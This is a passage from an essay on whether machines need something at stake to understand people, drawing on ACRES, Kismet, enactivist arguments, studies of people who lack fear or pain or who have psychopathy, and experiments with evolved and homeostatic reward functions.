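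In *Can computers feel?* (1987), Frijda and Swagerman argued that much of emotion follows from the problem an agent has to solve. An agent that has several concerns and can't predict what will happen needs a signal that an event is good or bad for one of them. Frijda and Swagerman identified this signal with pleasure and pain. The agent also needs to assess the event, and to have some responses ready for when there is no time to plan. Frijda and Swagerman therefore regarded emotions as what we observe when a system pursues several concerns in an uncertain world.

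Their program, ACRES, put the theory into practice. It exchanged typed messages with a user, and its designers gave it concerns such as staying in operation, receiving correct input and not waiting too long for it. Repeated typing errors would count against one of these concerns and change how the program responded. The concerns lasted throughout a session and affected behaviour much as Frijda's theory requires. Moffat, Frijda and Phaf (1993), in *Analysis of a computer model of emotions*, later examined the program's behaviour in detail and drew up further requirements for models of emotion, which they thought desirable in autonomous systems generally.

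It's harder to say what ACRES could lose. A user who shut it down could restart it from the same file, with the same concerns. Its concern with staying in operation was an entry in the program that a programmer could have deleted without making the rest work any worse, whereas a person who stopped caring about staying alive would probably not live long.

ACRES also had a use for information about its users, which the homeostat did not, but a user mattered to it only as a source of good or bad input. Its concerns gave it no reason to find out whether someone was typing badly because she was tired, upset or bored. In *Multiple Agents With Emotional Behaviour in The Blocks World*, Allen and Bench-Capon applied Frijda's theory to several agents in one simulated environment. But agents with concerns can share an environment without working out what the others are concerned about, since each can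 respond to what the others do to the blocks.

### Robots that drifted out of range

Cynthia Breazeal's Kismet, a robotic head built at MIT in the late 1990s, depended on people more directly. Three internal variables, which stood for needs for company, stimulation and rest, largely drove its behaviour. If no one came near, the variable for company drifted out of the range Breazeal had set, and Kismet began to look for faces and put on a sad expression. If someone moved too close or too fast, the variable drifted the other way and Kismet turned its head aside. People usually responded by coming closer or backing off, as they might with a baby, which brought the variable back into range.

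Kismet could also use pitch and loudness to classify a speaker's tone, for instance as praise or scolding. This was a small amount of cognitive empathy, or at least a step towards it. But a program with no need for company could run the same classifier and get the same answers. Kismet's needs affected when it sought people out and how it looked at them, but there is little reason to think they improved its reading of what anyone felt. Kismet also lost nothing when people ignored it, because the variable could stay out of range indefinitely without harming the robot.

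Lola Cañamero, who began designing agents with simulated physiology in the same decade, gave emotion a more specific role. In *Toward Affective Interactions*, Scarinzi and Cañamero (2022) describe emotion as a second level of control that can reorder a robot's motives and so help it survive. A robot looking for a charger might abandon the search when something threatens it. The symposium proceedings *Agents that Want and Like* (AISB, 2005) list a paper by Orlando Avila-García and Cañamero on using hormones to modulate perception in agents that choose actions by motivation. This approach partly meets Dreyfus's demand that needs should shape what an agent perceives, not only which item it picks from a list.

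Valenzo, Ciria and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics*, describe the general method as keeping a robot inside a "viability zone", the set of states in which it can still operate properly. In their example, a robot by Moioli and colleagues normally explored and avoided obstacles, but it looked for a light when a simulated fatigue hormone rose and for a black stripe in the arena when its battery was low. Unless there was a charger at the stripe, the stripe met the robot's need only in the sense that the designers had decided it would.

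### Judging the machines by the four marks

The table applies the four marks of a concern to the disposition in each machine that most resembles a need.

| Machine | Can things go better or worse for it? | Does this change what it notices or does? | Does the disposition last? | Is it more than a means? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostat | No. A displaced magnet does no damage | Its switches move, but no harm sets them off | Yes | Yes, it has no further aim |
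| Tortoise | Perhaps. It stops when its battery is flat | Yes, it approaches the hutch | Yes | Yes, it has no other job |
| Fungus eater | Perhaps. It can starve | Yes, it eats | Only until it has enough food | No, it eats to mine |
| ACRES | Doubtful. A user can restart it | Yes, its replies change | Yes | Yes, as far as the program goes |
| Kismet | No. The variable harms nothing | It looks for faces, but no harm sets this off | Yes | Yes, as far as the program goes |

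Lasting dispositions and behaviour that depends on an internal variable both turned out to be easy to build. Most of the machines also pass the last test, but this is weak evidence in their favour. Walter gave his tortoises no task besides recharging, so recharging could not be a means to another one. The machines do worst on the first mark, and it isn't obvious that more variables or better sensors would have helped.

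### Needs that belong to the designer

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that machines of this kind could not have needs. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he accused the cyberneticists, who explained purposes by feedback, of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo that steers towards a ship serves the purpose of the people who fired it. He also pointed out that a feedback machine exists whether it is running or switched off, while an organism must constantly replace the material it is made of and soon ceases to exist if it stops. Jonas concluded that an organism, unlike a machine, has a reason of its own to be concerned about what happens to it.

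Ezequiel Di Paolo took up the objection in 2003 in a paper on robots modelled on organisms. He belongs to the enactive school in cognitive science, which holds that minds grow out of the activity by which living things sustain themselves. He had followed Ashby's example himself by simulating a robot whose artificial neurons changed their connections when their activity went out of bounds. After he swapped its left and right light sensors, the robot gradually recovered the ability to approach a light. But he did not think this gave the robot a purpose. He had chosen the bounds, and the robot's continued existence did not depend on them.

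If an engineer rewrote Kismet so that it needed to see something blue every ten minutes instead of a face, it would search for blue objects just as persistently. The variable is vital only because the designer declared it vital, so it matters to the designer rather than to the robot. Nobody could rewrite a bacterium to need blue objects instead of sugar, because the bacterium makes and repairs itself out of the sugar. The same objection applies when designers express a need as reward. It is less convincing against Walter's tortoise, which could not have run without a charged battery however he designed it. But the tortoise didn't use its battery to keep itself in existence, and running wore it out sooner than sitting unused would have.

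Enactivists call the missing condition precariousness, meaning that the system must keep acting or cease to exist. Being fragile isn't enough, since a wine glass doesn't have to do anything to remain a wine glass. A candle flame is precarious without being alive. It keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, and would go out if it stopped, yet few people would say that it cares. In 2009 Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke therefore set two requirements for an enactive form of AI. The system must produce and maintain itself as a distinct thing, and it must regulate its dealings with its surroundings according to whether they help or endanger it. The flame arguably meets the first requirement but not the second, since it doesn't turn away from a draught. The tortoise did turn away from obstacles, but it fails the first requirement because it didn't produce itself.

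A need that engineers put into a machine could still seemingly be the machine's own, since organisms did not choose their needs either. A baby's need for milk comes from evolution, and nobody concludes that the need isn't the baby's. This seems to answer the simplest objection, that a need can't be a machine's own if somebody put it there. It does not answer the argument from precariousness, which concerns what a need does now, whatever its origin. A baby without milk will die, while Kismet without company will stay in perfect working order. An enactivist can accept that engineers might one day build something with needs of its own, provided that it really had to maintain itself once they had finished. Some later robots, which engineers made fragile on purpose, are a partial response to this argument.

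Precariousness isn't enough for understanding people, since a bacterium is precarious and understands nobody. Much of what matters to people, such as the embarrassment of the woman with the rat in her jeans, also has little to do with staying in existence. An agent that had to keep itself from falling apart might grasp something about hunger or fear of injury, but it would also need a stake in what others think of it before it had anything like her reason to blush. Scarinzi and Cañamero themselves propose a robot with a body that can be moved by a person's expression and respond in turn. They say the purpose is to let the robot help shape the encounter, not to give it a better understanding of the human.

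## What people who lack fear or pain understand of others: studies since 1994

None of these machines understood people well enough to show whether having needs would help. People who lack one particular vulnerability allow a better test, similar to Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft's proposal to look at what happens when a faculty is missing. If observers use their own fear to recognise fear in others, as simulation theory implies, then somebody who feels little fear should be bad at recognising it but about as good as anyone else at recognising joy. Similar reasoning applies to pain. People who lack fear or pain are rare, and each differs from other people in more than one way, so the studies only approximate removing one vulnerability and leaving the rest of the person unchanged.

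### A patient who could not recognise frightened faces

A woman known to researchers as S.M. has Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition that destroyed almost all of her amygdala on both sides of the brain. The amygdala is a small structure that helps people and other animals respond to danger. In 1994 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues reported that S.M. had trouble recognising fear in faces, but no trouble recognising whose faces they were. *Fear and the Human Amygdala* (Adolphs, Tranel and colleagues, 1995) described the problem in more detail. S.M. was then 30, with normal eyesight and an IQ in the low average range.

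They showed her 39 photographs of faces, six for each of six emotions and three neutral, and asked her to rate from 0 to 5 how happy, sad, disgusted, angry, afraid and surprised each face looked. She did this four times. For comparison, they tested seven people without brain damage, 12 with damage outside the amygdala and six with damage to the amygdala on one side only. S.M.'s average ratings of fear in frightened faces, and of surprise in surprised ones, were 5 standard deviations below the average of the 12 brain-damaged controls. Her ratings of anger were 3 standard deviations below, and her ratings of the other emotions were within 1. The people with damage on one side rated all the faces much as the controls did.

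S.M. could see that the frightened faces showed an emotion. When the researchers asked which one, she suggested surprise, anger, disgust, sadness and occasionally fear, but never happiness. She rated the frightened faces as more "afraid" than any other faces, though her ratings were much too low.

She also knew a good deal about fear. She said that people are afraid when someone threatens them or when they are alone in a dark alley at night, and that their hearts pound and they may scream or run. When she sorted 28 emotion words into piles by similarity, she put "afraid" with "scared", "worried", "terrified" and "alarmed". She had taken a correspondence course in drawing and drew five other expressions skilfully from memory, but she said she did not know what a frightened face would look like. After several failed attempts she drew a cowering figure with its hair on end, the only one of her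 six drawings that did not show the face from the front.

Adolphs and colleagues concluded that the amygdala links the sight of a frightened face to what a person knows about fear, and that S.M. had lost this link but kept much of the knowledge. Someone who knew as much about embarrassment as S.M. knew about fear could probably translate Haugeland's "sheepish", even if she didn't recognize embarrassment in people's faces.

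It was less clear whether S.M. lacked fear. Adolphs and colleagues thought she probably did not experience it normally, because they had found no convincing evidence that she felt frightened when she should. But in 1995 their measurements of her bodily responses were still preliminary.

### The argument from paired deficits

Alvin Goldman and Chandra Sripada argued in 2005 that cases like this one support simulation theory. They had found reports that people who had trouble producing fear, disgust or anger also had trouble recognising the same emotion in faces.

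Theory-theorists have difficulty explaining the pattern. If people recognise disgust by applying knowledge about wrinkled noses, it is unclear why someone who loses the capacity for disgust should also lose that knowledge but keep their knowledge about frowns. The two losses should occur together if people use their own capacity for disgust to recognise it in others.

Goldman and Sripada considered four ways this might work. An observer might try out one emotion after another until she finds one that would produce the expression she sees. She might copy the expression slightly with her own facial muscles, which would give her a trace of the emotion. Her brain might skip the muscles and represent how making the expression would feel. Or the sight of the face might directly activate the system that produces the emotion in her. Goldman seems to have preferred this last explanation. Each explanation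 requires the observer to have a working system for the emotion.

In *A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage* (2005), Adolphs's group recorded where S.M. looked when she examined faces. Whatever the expression, she did not spontaneously look at the eyes as other people do. This affected her recognition of fear most, because the eyes are the most important feature for identifying it. When the researchers told her to look at the eyes, her recognition of frightened faces became entirely normal, but according to BioEd Online she needed constant reminding. In a later study, the group found that S.M. looked almost only at the mouth when she was face to face with someone.

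S.M.'s amygdala was still damaged when she recognised frightened faces, so recognising them does not require an intact amygdala. This greatly weakens fear as evidence for Goldman and Sripada's view. S.M. failed because she lacked information about the eyes, and a theory-theorist can explain that as easily as a simulation theorist. The finding does not affect the pair's evidence from disgust and anger, though it would now be worth knowing where those patients look.

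Simulation theorists can reply that S.M. may have simulated fear with parts of the brain that the disease had spared. She may also have worked out the answer from what she knew, for instance that frightened people open their eyes wide. Adolphs and colleagues had suggested in 1995 that she sometimes did this. If so, she reached a normal score by a method that requires no fear, and a machine could presumably use it too.

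Results from other patients are mixed. When researchers showed S.M. and a second woman with similar damage whole bodies instead of faces, both could recognise fear from posture and movement. But an earlier patient, a man, had failed to recognise fear in postures and voices as well as faces. Adolphs and Tranel, in *Recognition of facial emotion in nine individuals with bilateral amygdala damage*, found that most of the nine had trouble with several negative emotions besides fear, while some had no trouble at all. The researchers could not explain these differences. If people had to be able to feel fear in order to recognise it, the results should be more consistent.

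The eye finding somewhat supports Hubert Dreyfus's view that people's needs make the relevant things stand out. S.M. could use the information in a person's eyes, but the eyes did not attract her attention. BioEd Online quotes Adolphs as saying that the damaged area may direct where and how people look, since nobody can take in everything at once. But S.M. also neglected the eyes in happy faces, so she may lack a general mechanism for picking out what is important in a face. That might explain her gaze as much as any lack of fear does.

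### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain, a condition called congenital insensitivity to pain. They break bones and burn themselves without noticing. Sophie de Grouchy held that a person must have been in pain repeatedly to sympathise with the pain of others. If she was right, people with this condition should be largely unmoved when others are hurt.

In 2006, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues asked people born unable to feel pain to judge other people's pain from different kinds of evidence. These patients rated injuries described in words about as painful as control participants did, and they were about as likely to see pain in faces. But when they watched videos of accidents in which the victim did not visibly or audibly react, their pain ratings were lower on average and varied more than the controls' ratings, and they found the videos less unpleasant.

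The tasks differ in how much the observer has to imagine. A grimace shows how much an injury hurts, and most adults have heard that burns are extremely painful. With a silent video of an accident, an observer has to imagine the pain, and the patients had no experience of their own to estimate it from. This fits Adam Smith's remark that people judge others' feelings by their own. It is also the clearest support in these studies for the performance claim, although the patients did give ratings, which were too low but not random.

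Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy did better, giving higher ratings of other people's pain. Danziger's group found no such relation among the controls. Perhaps the controls could rely on their own experience of pain, so their general empathy mattered less.

In 2009 Danziger's group scanned patients' brains while they looked at people in pain. *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in doctors, explains that the sight activated the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex in patients and controls alike. Both regions are also active when people are in pain themselves, and many researchers had taken this overlap as a sign that observers relive the pain they see. The patients can't have been reliving it, because they don't feel pain. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* mentions two possible explanations. The regions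 may respond to anything important, painful or not, or the patients may have activated them indirectly, by thinking about the other person's situation. The patients used additional areas at the front of the brain, which supports the second explanation.

The patients can also feel distress at the sight of an injury. *Pain suffering and the self* cites them, along with people born without a limb, as evidence that this distress doesn't require the bodily sensation that would normally go with it. This is a problem for de Grouchy's account, at least if she meant that people can learn to be moved by pain only by feeling it themselves. She could perhaps answer that fever, exhaustion and other things also cause what she called the general discomfort of the body, and that these patients have felt plenty of it.

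### Painkillers that contain no drug

People born without pain have had a lifetime to find other ways of understanding it, so studying them cannot show how everyone else understands it. Markus Rütgen and colleagues investigated this in 2015 using placebos. Many people feel less pain after taking an inert pill they believe is a strong painkiller, and the researchers asked whether they would also respond less to somebody else's pain.

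*Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain* reports that naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioids, affected both people's own pain and their empathy for pain in others. Hypnosis that dulled people's own pain also reduced their brain responses to pain in others. These experiments are better evidence than brain scans showing that the two kinds of pain activate overlapping areas, because the researchers changed people's own pain and observed the effect on their response to others' pain. The results suggest that, in people who can feel pain, feeling it and seeing it in someone else normally involve some of the same processes.

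It is less certain which processes are involved both in feeling pain and in empathizing with it. *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* reports that a placebo reduced activity in the posterior insula, a region that processes the sensory side of pain. But Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, tested for an effect specific to the bodily sensation and found none. Observers may share the unpleasantness of another person's pain without feeling where or how it hurts.

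The placebo results are compatible with the studies of people who never feel pain. The placebo studies concern how people with a normal sense of pain usually respond, whereas Danziger's patients show that people can reach most of the same judgements in at least one other way. Much of what the placebo weakened was also affective empathy, and a volunteer who is less troubled by someone's electric shock may still know that it hurts.

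### Psychopathy and indifference to others

Psychopathy is a group of personality traits that includes impulsiveness, manipulation and a marked lack of empathy. Clinicians in prisons assess it with a two-part checklist. The first part covers traits such as callousness and shallow emotions, and the second covers irresponsibility and criminal behaviour.

It is an exaggeration to call people with psychopathy fearless. In *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (2019), a meta-analysis of male offenders, scores on the first part of the psychopathy checklist, which covers callousness, had a correlation of −0.22 with responses to threat, based on 12 studies and 1,112 men. Zero would mean no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one, so the more callous men responded only somewhat less to threats. Scores on the second part had almost no relation to threat responses. Psychopathy more reliably reduces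 concern for other people. A man with psychopathy can still have plenty at stake, including money, status and his release date, so studies of psychopathy test whether an observer needs to care about others to understand them.

Most of the evidence suggests that such people are slightly worse at understanding others. A 2012 meta-analysis by Amy Dawel and colleagues found that people with more psychopathic traits were worse at recognising emotions, mainly in faces. They also had trouble with emotions other than fear and sadness, which would not be expected if a shortage of one emotion were the cause. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 142 results from 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found a correlation of −0.126 between psychopathic traits and scores on theory of mind tests. Psychopathic traits therefore accounted for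 less than 2% of the variation in scores. The correlation did not differ significantly between tasks about thoughts and tasks about feelings. In prisons and psychiatric institutions, where one would expect the most severe cases, it was −0.107 and not statistically significant.

Individual studies have often found no difference in theory of mind between people with psychopathy and people without it. In *Theory of Mind, Social Desirability, and Unlikely Symptom Reporting in Offenders*, Nentjes, Bernstein and colleagues gave a standard test to 42 offenders with psychopathy, 40 without it and 26 people who were not offenders, and the groups did equally well. Such results are weak evidence that psychopathy has no effect, because the typical study had only about a 22% chance of detecting a correlation as small as the one Song and colleagues found, by their calculation. But the results also show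 that any effect is modest. Many people who care very little about others can say what others think and feel nearly as well as anyone else.

*The relationship between psychopathy and autism* summarises a study of 110 people by Patricia Lockwood and colleagues. People with more psychopathic traits shared other people's feelings less but were no worse at taking their perspective. People with more autistic traits showed the opposite pattern. Either cognitive or affective empathy can therefore be impaired without the other.

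In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 male prisoners while they imagined someone else in pain. The 37 who scored high on the psychopathy checklist did not show the empathy this usually produces. In *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing*, 100 female students looked at pictures of injuries. The more callous students had weaker brain responses when they imagined the injury happening to another person, but not when they imagined it happening to themselves. Being vulnerable oneself is therefore not enough for affective empathy, so giving a machine something to lose may not make it care about people.

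### Taking a perspective without being asked

Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018), in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, note that psychopathic offenders behave as if they never considered what others are thinking, yet most studies find that they can work it out. The researchers suspected that the usual tests miss the problem because participants are told to consider someone else's point of view.

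The participants were male prisoners in the United States. The researchers classed 22 of them as psychopathic and 28 as clearly not. Each prisoner looked at pictures of a cartoon figure standing in a room with dots on the walls. Sometimes the figure could see all the dots, and sometimes a few were behind it. In some trials the prisoner had to say how many dots the figure could see, and in others how many he himself could see.

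The psychopathic prisoners answered accurately when asked how many dots the figure could see, and the number they could see themselves interfered with their answers about as much as it did for the other men. They differed from the other men when asked how many dots they could see themselves. Most people are slower or less accurate at this when the figure sees a different number, even though the figure is irrelevant to the question. Psychologists take this interference as a sign that people register another's point of view whether they intend to or not. The psychopathic prisoners did not show this interference, and the less of it a man showed, the more assault charges he tended to have. In a Yale University press release that Medical Xpress (2018) republished, Arielle Baskin-Sommers, one of the three researchers, said that psychopaths seem to consider other people's thoughts only when they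 have a specific goal that requires it.

*Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits* notes that researchers disagree about whether the task measures perspective-taking at all. The figure might draw attention to the dots it is facing, as an arrow would. If so, the psychopathic prisoners were less distractible, or better at ignoring what did not concern them, and the result is weak evidence about theory of mind. Counting the dots that a cartoon figure can see is also very different from noticing that a colleague is hurt.

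Even on the less favourable reading, the result resembles the one for S.M. Both she and the prisoners could use information about another person when told to, but did so less readily without instruction. The causes probably differ, because Drayton and colleagues studied men who care little about others, whereas S.M. has a damaged brain structure and is not known to be callous.

### What the losses leave intact

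Verbal knowledge of other people is the least impaired ability in these groups. S.M. could explain what frightens people, the patients who had never felt pain could rate injuries from a description, and people with psychopathy mostly pass tests of what others believe. The ability to answer a direct question about someone is nearly as intact, provided the observer has the right information. People who have never felt pain are worse at estimating the pain of an injury when they can't see a reaction, and people with psychopathy share others' distress less. S.M. does not look at people's eyes unless prompted, and psychopathic prisoners may not register another person's view unless they have a reason to.

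This is evidence against a strong version of the performance claim, on which people without a given vulnerability could not recognise it in others. It fits better with a weaker version, on which they can recognise it when asked but may not think about it unprompted. In the meeting where the manager read out the employee's mistake, nobody asked her co-workers how she felt. A co-worker who could have answered correctly but never thought to ask himself would have brought the joke up again at lunch, and she could reasonably have said that he didn't understand her.

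Standard tests may also exaggerate how well people who lack fear or pain understand others. Zaki and Ochsner, in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Sharing and Understanding Others' Emotions*, point out that experimenters usually present either a moving face or a written story, and each favours one way of understanding people. In ordinary life, a friend might look uneasy, say she has lost her job, and start to cry, and an observer has to combine these cues. People seem to use both feeling and inference to do this, so a loss that hardly affects a written test could matter more in conversation.

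These studies don't show that a machine with no stakes would understand others as well as these people do. S.M. has a great deal to lose even if she is rarely afraid, and a man who cannot feel pain can still be lonely, ashamed or worried about his children. Each can understand the missing feeling partly by comparing it with feelings they do have. A machine to which nothing mattered could not make that comparison, and no study of people can remove every stake at once.

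These people also grew up among others who had what they lacked. A child who feels no pain hears her parents shout when she touches the stove, sees her brother cry when he falls, and learns when her family corrects her for misjudging how much something hurts. S.M. probably had a further advantage. Adolphs and colleagues thought that her amygdala had deteriorated gradually in late childhood and adolescence, so she may first have formed a normal idea of fear by being afraid. A language model learns from what such families have written but has not grown up in one.

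The failures in these studies do not transfer easily to machines either. S.M. missed fear in faces because of where she looked, and a program that processes a whole photograph would not have that difficulty. A reader of a story has even less need to search for what is important, because the author has already selected it. Drayton and colleagues tested whether prisoners take account of what someone else thinks without being told to, and it may be more useful to test machines for the same thing. Some language models show a similar gap, in that they are better at stating what someone believes than at using that belief to predict behaviour, although a lack of concern need not be the reason.

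## Motives from reward and artificial evolution, 1991 to 2026

S.M. and the patients who had never felt pain still had plenty at stake without anyone supplying it, but a machine's motives need a source. Cynthia Breazeal chose which variables should count as Kismet's needs, and enactivists object that such needs matter only to the designer. Since about 1990, some researchers have tried to avoid making that choice by building simulated worlds in which programs can succeed or fail, then using selection or an automatic search to find out which motives a program should have.

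### Creatures that inherit their likes and dislikes

David Ackley and Michael Littman asked in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992, usually dated 1991 in later papers) whether a creature could learn if its only feedback came from natural selection. The journalist Kevin Kelly reports in *Out of Control* that Ackley said he had chosen death as the least informative teacher possible.

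A creature cannot learn from its own death, so Ackley and Littman let each one inherit a way of rating situations as good or bad. It could learn from these ratings while it was alive.

The creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, predators, walls, and trees to hide in. As Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (1993), each had two small neural networks. The evaluation network turned what the creature could see, together with its energy level, into a number for how good the situation was. It stayed the same throughout the creature's life. The action network chose which way to move, and it changed with experience. Each step went as follows:

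1. The creature rated its present situation.
2. It compared this rating with the one from the step before.
3. If the rating had gone up, learning made its last move more probable in similar situations. If the rating had gone down, learning made the move less probable.
4. The adjusted action network picked the next move.

A creature died if it ran out of energy or a predator killed it. A creature with enough energy reproduced, either by copying its genes with a few random changes or by combining them with a neighbour's. The genes set the evaluation network and the starting state of the action network. The creatures received no score for how well they were doing. A creature that had inherited a preference for walls over plants would have learned to stay near walls and starved.

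Ackley and Littman measured how long populations took to die out. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest, and those that only learned lasted almost as long. Populations that only evolved died out much sooner.

The original paper did not report how much its results varied and left out many of the settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo therefore rebuilt the simulation for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and ran each type of creature 4,000 times. They stopped every run at 2,000 steps and counted populations still alive at that point as having lasted 2,000 steps.

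| Type of creature | Average survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075.5 |
| Learning only | 1,014.6 |
| Random networks that never change | 905.4 |
| Random walk | 863.8 |
| Evolution only | 836.9 |

As in the original, creatures that both learned and evolved lasted longest, followed by those that only learned, but creatures that only evolved did worse than those that wandered at random. More importantly, creatures that did both lasted only about 6% longer than those that only learned, even though no selection had improved the learners' evaluation networks. How the creatures represented their behaviour made a bigger difference. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of if-then rules, creatures that only learned lasted 1,149.1 steps, longer than the neural-network creatures that did both.

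This is weak evidence that evolved motives aren't useful, because 2,000 steps leave little time for evolution. Ackley and Littman followed one successful population for millions of steps. In much larger simulated worlds, with more than 60,000 agents at a time, foraging by sight has evolved without any learning objective or reward. Still, the new figures make it hard to cite the original experiment as proof that creatures survive because they have inherited the right likes and dislikes.

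### Motives that fade

Mitchell and Forrest describe how, in the long runs, the genes behind "being near food is good" hardly varied between creatures in the early generations, while the genes for the initial action network varied a good deal. Later the pattern reversed. Ackley and Littman's explanation was that the early creatures had to learn to approach food, and could do so only if they rated it correctly. Their descendants were born approaching food, so mutations that spoiled the rating did little harm and accumulated.

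They also observed an effect they called shielding, in which good inborn behaviour protects a bad evaluation network from selection. For instance, a creature born with a strong tendency to run from predators could rate predators as pleasant and still survive, as long as it ran before it had learned not to.

An observer watching two creatures head for a plant could not tell whether both rated plants as good or one had only inherited the movement. Apparently purposeful behaviour is therefore poor evidence of a motive, even in a creature that evolved under threat of death. The result also suggests that evolution will preserve a motive when the right behaviour changes too fast for genes to encode it. This plausibly applies to human social life, since nobody could be born knowing whom to trust at work. People who are born caring what others think of them have a reason to find out.

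### A reward for something other than success

Ackley and Littman's creatures needed many generations to acquire a useful evaluation. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) searched more directly for a good reward function, a rule that assigns a reward to each situation. They defined success for an agent, then tested thousands of reward functions to find the one that led to the most success over the agent's lifetime.

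They called the measure of success fitness. If *h* is everything that happens to an agent that learns from reward function *r*, and *F*(*h*) is the fitness this adds up to, the best reward function is

r* = the *r* that makes the average of *F*(*h*) as large as possible,

where the average runs over all the environments in which the agent might find itself. One might expect the best reward to be fitness itself, so that an agent gets a reward exactly when it succeeds. In both of their experiments, it was something else.

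In the first, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a small grid of four connected rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating made it not hungry for one step, and each such step added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing. But an agent that was thirsty could not eat, and after a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at every step. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, and the best one gave these rewards:

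| | Hungry | Not hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | −0.05 | 1.0 |
| Not thirsty | −0.01 | 0.5 |

The agent spent most of its life hungry, so the left-hand column matters most. There, being thirsty is 0.04 worse than not being thirsty, although thirst in itself doesn't affect fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst. An agent rewarded only for eating had to discover, through many failed attempts at the food, that a trip to the other corner would eventually let it eat. An agent with the small penalty had a reason to drink straight away. But the penalty had to be the right size, because some reward functions made not being thirsty so attractive that the agent drank far more often and didn't eat enough.

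The second experiment produced something more like curiosity. Food was kept in two boxes, and the agent could eat only in the step after it began to open one. In one version the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in that time could raise its fitness. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent a smaller penalty for a half-open box than for a closed one. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes and had already learned how to open them when the food appeared, while agents with a fitness-based reward had to start learning about boxes at that point.

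Rewarding agents for exploring in general would have been simpler, but *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) points out two drawbacks. Such agents may drop behaviour that helps them survive because something else is more novel, and the designer has still decided in advance that exploring comes first.

The thirst experiment bears on the requirement that a concern be more than a means to something else. Water mattered to the researchers, and to fitness, only as a means to food, but the agent was penalised for thirst itself. If somebody had removed the food, thirst would still have been penalised and the agent would have kept drinking. Similarly, people eat because they are hungry, and most give no thought to their reproductive success. So a motive can begin as a means to reproductive success or a designer's goal and still be an end in itself for the agent that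 has it. But the "thirsty" agent was only a program with a variable set to one of two values. It never died, and 75,000 steps of failure would have left it in the same condition as success.

### Motives that include other agents

The motives in these experiments all concerned only the agent itself, and an agent that understood people would presumably also need motives that concerned others. In 2019 Jane Wang and colleagues tried to evolve such motives. In one of their games, several players collect apples beside a river, and the apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty. Players are rewarded for eating apples but not for cleaning the river, so each does best if somebody else cleans. Agents that learn only from their own rewards usually end up with a dirty river and very few apples.

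Wang and colleagues gave the players a second, internal reward. A small neural network computed it from how well all the players had been doing, and evolution adjusted that network while the players learned how to act. This helped little when groups formed at random and selection favoured the individuals that had collected most, because a player that evolved to clean helped its competitors collect more. It worked much better when everyone in a group shared one reward network and networks were selected by how much the whole group collected.

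The players came to help others because doing so brought an internal reward. Neither Frijda and Swagerman's ACRES nor any of the other machines built with needs could do this. Evolution produced this motive only because the researchers arranged selection to favour groups, and that choice determined much of what the motive would be.

### Reward as a return to balance

Searching for a reward function is expensive, and animals suggest a shortcut. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin combined reinforcement learning with homeostasis. An animal has internal states, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with a set point where it ought to be. Its drive is the distance of these states from their set points, and its reward is the fall in drive. With squared distance and two internal states,

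drive = (set point₁ − state₁)² + (set point₂ − state₂)²

reward = drive before − drive after.

Suppose the animal's two states are energy and water, each with a set point of 10, and the animal is at (6, 9). Its drive is 4² + 1² = 17. It eats food worth 3 units of energy, which takes it to (9, 9) and lowers its drive to 1² + 1² = 2, so the reward is 17 − 2 = 15. If it eats the same amount again, it goes past its energy set point to (12, 9). Its drive rises to 2² + 1² = 5, and the reward is 2 − 5 = −3. The second helping is bad for the animal because its condition has changed, even though the food is the same.

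Keramati and Gutkin's formula also allows measures other than squared distance. With ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum, the reward for the first meal would be about 2.7 for the animal at (6, 9), but only about 0.9 if it were badly dehydrated, at (6, 2). The drop seems right, since very thirsty animals tend to lose interest in food. With squared distance, the reward is 15 in both cases.

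One might worry that an agent could collect reward by starving itself and then eating. It can't. Letting its drive rise from 2 to 17 costs it 15, and eating its way back earns 15. Since later rewards count for slightly less, it ends up worse off. More generally, if D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives that follow, the discounted total of all rewards comes to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …),

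so the agent gets the most reward by keeping its drive as low as it can for as long as it lives. Maximizing reward and staying in balance are the same task, as Keramati and Gutkin proved. Because the agent learns, it can also act ahead of time, for example by eating before a long journey. Kismet could only react once a variable had drifted out of range.

This gives a natural account of why the same thing can matter to an agent at one time and not at another, which Hubert Dreyfus thought a list of objectives could never capture. The set points are another matter. In an animal, the set point for temperature is where it is because proteins stop working if the body gets much hotter. Unless something in the machine breaks down when the number is wrong, homeostatic reward has the same weakness as Kismet's needs. (Later researchers tried making one agent's drive depend on another's condition, and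 building machines that really could break.)

### Whether a reward is an interest

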